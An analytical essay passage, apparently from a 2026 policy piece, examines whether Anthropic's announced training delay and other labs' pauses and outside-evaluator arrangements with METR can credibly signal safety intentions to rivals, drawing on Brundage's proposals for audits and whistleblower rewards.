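Tech Trenches asks how outsiders would know that Anthropic's delay happened at all. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, and Anthropic decides when its standards are met. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pre-training other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that Amodei had spoken so publicly about the delay that someone inside the company would expose it if it were fake.

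There are two better reasons to think that the delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed it on 26 October, among the risks to investors in the prospectus for its share sale. A false statement there carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches accepts that something slipped. METR also saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or ideas would hold Anthropic back over the next year, although it had little confidence in that finding. This counts against the suspicion that the company was presenting a shortage as a virtue, but it doesn't rule out a convenient gap in the training schedule.

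Another objection concerns the share sale. Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised about $81 billion. Amodei's essay appeared eleven days later, and the shares rose about 7% that morning. If investors reward a company for holding back, it may lose little by doing so, and rivals should discount the act. But Tech Trenches concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, and investors had known of the delay since October. The price rise is therefore weak evidence of how much they thought the delay would cost. A stronger reason to discount the act is that Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models ten days before the listing.

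Others suspect that the company wants favourable regulation. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading lab to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next, and Anthropic has itself adopted a 14-day wait. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, objects in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that such rules let established labs shut out smaller ones. Tech Trenches adds that a draft bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress was much weaker than Amodei's essay. The bill let the government ask a federal judge to halt a model only if it posed an immediate danger of causing over $1 billion of damage, or of killing or badly injuring more than 50 people. A company's private requests are probably better evidence of what it wants than its public ones. But the essay asks for rules that would bind Anthropic too, and for states to remain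 free to go further in most areas.

RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defended Anthropic's position as consistent, since a lab that expects others to build the technology less safely can reasonably ask everyone to slow down and still refuse to stop alone. He also read restraint as a sign of strength, guessing that US labs found a delay easier to accept because they had become less worried about Chinese competitors catching up.

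### What the rivals did

| Date in 2026 | Act | What rivals did next |
|---|---|---|
| **7 August** | OpenAI slows Astra | On 14 August Anthropic says that its safeguards make a pause unnecessary |
| **18 August** | OpenAI announces its training pause | On 31 August Anthropic discloses that it paused some training too |
| **12 September** | Anthropic calls for a slower pace and promises to admit outside evaluators | OpenAI pledges to do the same; Meta's chief executive implies that no industry-wide slowdown is needed |
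| **28 September** | Reuters reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Google releases four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November |
| **30 November** | Anthropic announces its delay | OpenAI calls the same day for limits on superintelligence, without announcing a matching delay |

None of these responses clearly shows one lab stopping because another had. Judging by the dates, Anthropic's pause comes closest, but it lasted several weeks and was mostly over by 31 August, so it probably began before OpenAI announced its own pause. It was probably under way even while Anthropic was saying it had no need to pause its most capable models.

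Labs were much quicker to copy words than actions. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest labs took nine hours to endorse a slower pace after Amodei's September essay. Labs give up little by endorsing a slowdown as long as nobody has to begin. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said less in favour of slowing down but pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security.

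Freedom Bunker quotes Logan Kilpatrick, a Google manager, as saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Google's releases are hard to interpret, because an outsider would see the same releases whether Google thought the danger small or agreed with Anthropic about the danger and decided that it could not wait.

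### Letting outsiders look

The promise to admit outside evaluators served instead to show good faith. Amodei conceded in September that Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages and yet "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. The offer is credible because inviting outsiders in is riskier for a lab with something to hide. It gives no direct evidence about danger, but it can make the lab's later claims easier to believe.

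Anthropic kept its promise in October by giving six METR researchers laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR will publish its own assessments and that Anthropic can remove only narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed the commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI but thought neither lab was giving the full access it had promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

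An earlier METR project, run from August to October under looser terms, shows what outside checking can achieve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that the company's own use of AI probably explained most of the increase. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Readers could learn only from this review that an informed outsider disagreed with the lab about the threshold.

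People believed METR after doubting the labs. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi noted with some exasperation that many observers changed their forecasts after METR's report, although people inside the labs had been saying much the same for months. The theory of cheap talk predicts this, since a lab can gain by exaggerating its progress and an independent evaluator has less reason to. But METR also had scores from unreleased models, so some observers may have been responding to new data and might have believed the same figures from Anthropic.

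Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He is probably right, and this is a serious obstacle to signalling between labs. The evidence most likely to convince a rival that AI is speeding up its own development would also show the rival how to do it. From what remained, rivals could learn mainly that Anthropic was moving quickly, which close competitors might take as a reason to hurry.

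### Making such acts easier to read

Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2019 OpenAI paper, addressed this obstacle before the 2024 US election. His *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* asks how a developer can show outsiders that its work is not a serious danger to them without giving up trade secrets, privacy or security. One of his answers is a neutral auditor who confirms specific claims without releasing the evidence behind them. For the November delay, METR's researchers could confirm the planned start date, the actual one and what the computers did in between, none of which would help a competitor build anything. Brundage also notes that AI development needs large amounts of computing power, which outsiders can track.

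An audit depends on what auditors see and when they see it. Brundage mentions a lab that deceives its auditors by choosing which model to show them. Anton Leicht argues for a permanent outside presence in labs because labs make many important decisions, such as how to set up a training run, long before release. An evaluator already inside could confirm a pause as it happens, while rivals can still respond to it.

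Brundage also proposes paying whistleblowers who report false claims, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial fraud. A reward would make an insider more likely to expose a fake pause than conscience alone. False statements in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so a lab that repeated its claims about pauses in that kind of document would be easier to believe than one that made them only in an essay.

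OpenAI's test results let others judge how dangerous Astra was, and its figure of 20% for monitoring is one of the few costs that any lab has put a number on. A rival needs to know both the danger and the cost, because the same delay means more from a lab that lost three months of sales than from one whose model wasn't ready. Brundage suggests that labs could build trust by exchanging such details a little at a time, each disclosing more as the other does, so that neither has to expose itself first.

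Governments could also require the disclosures, so that no company takes a commercial risk by going first. If Congress required a safety measure itself, such as the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes for every leading lab, rivals would no longer need to be persuaded to wait. But they would learn nothing from seeing another lab wait, unless it waited longer than the law required.
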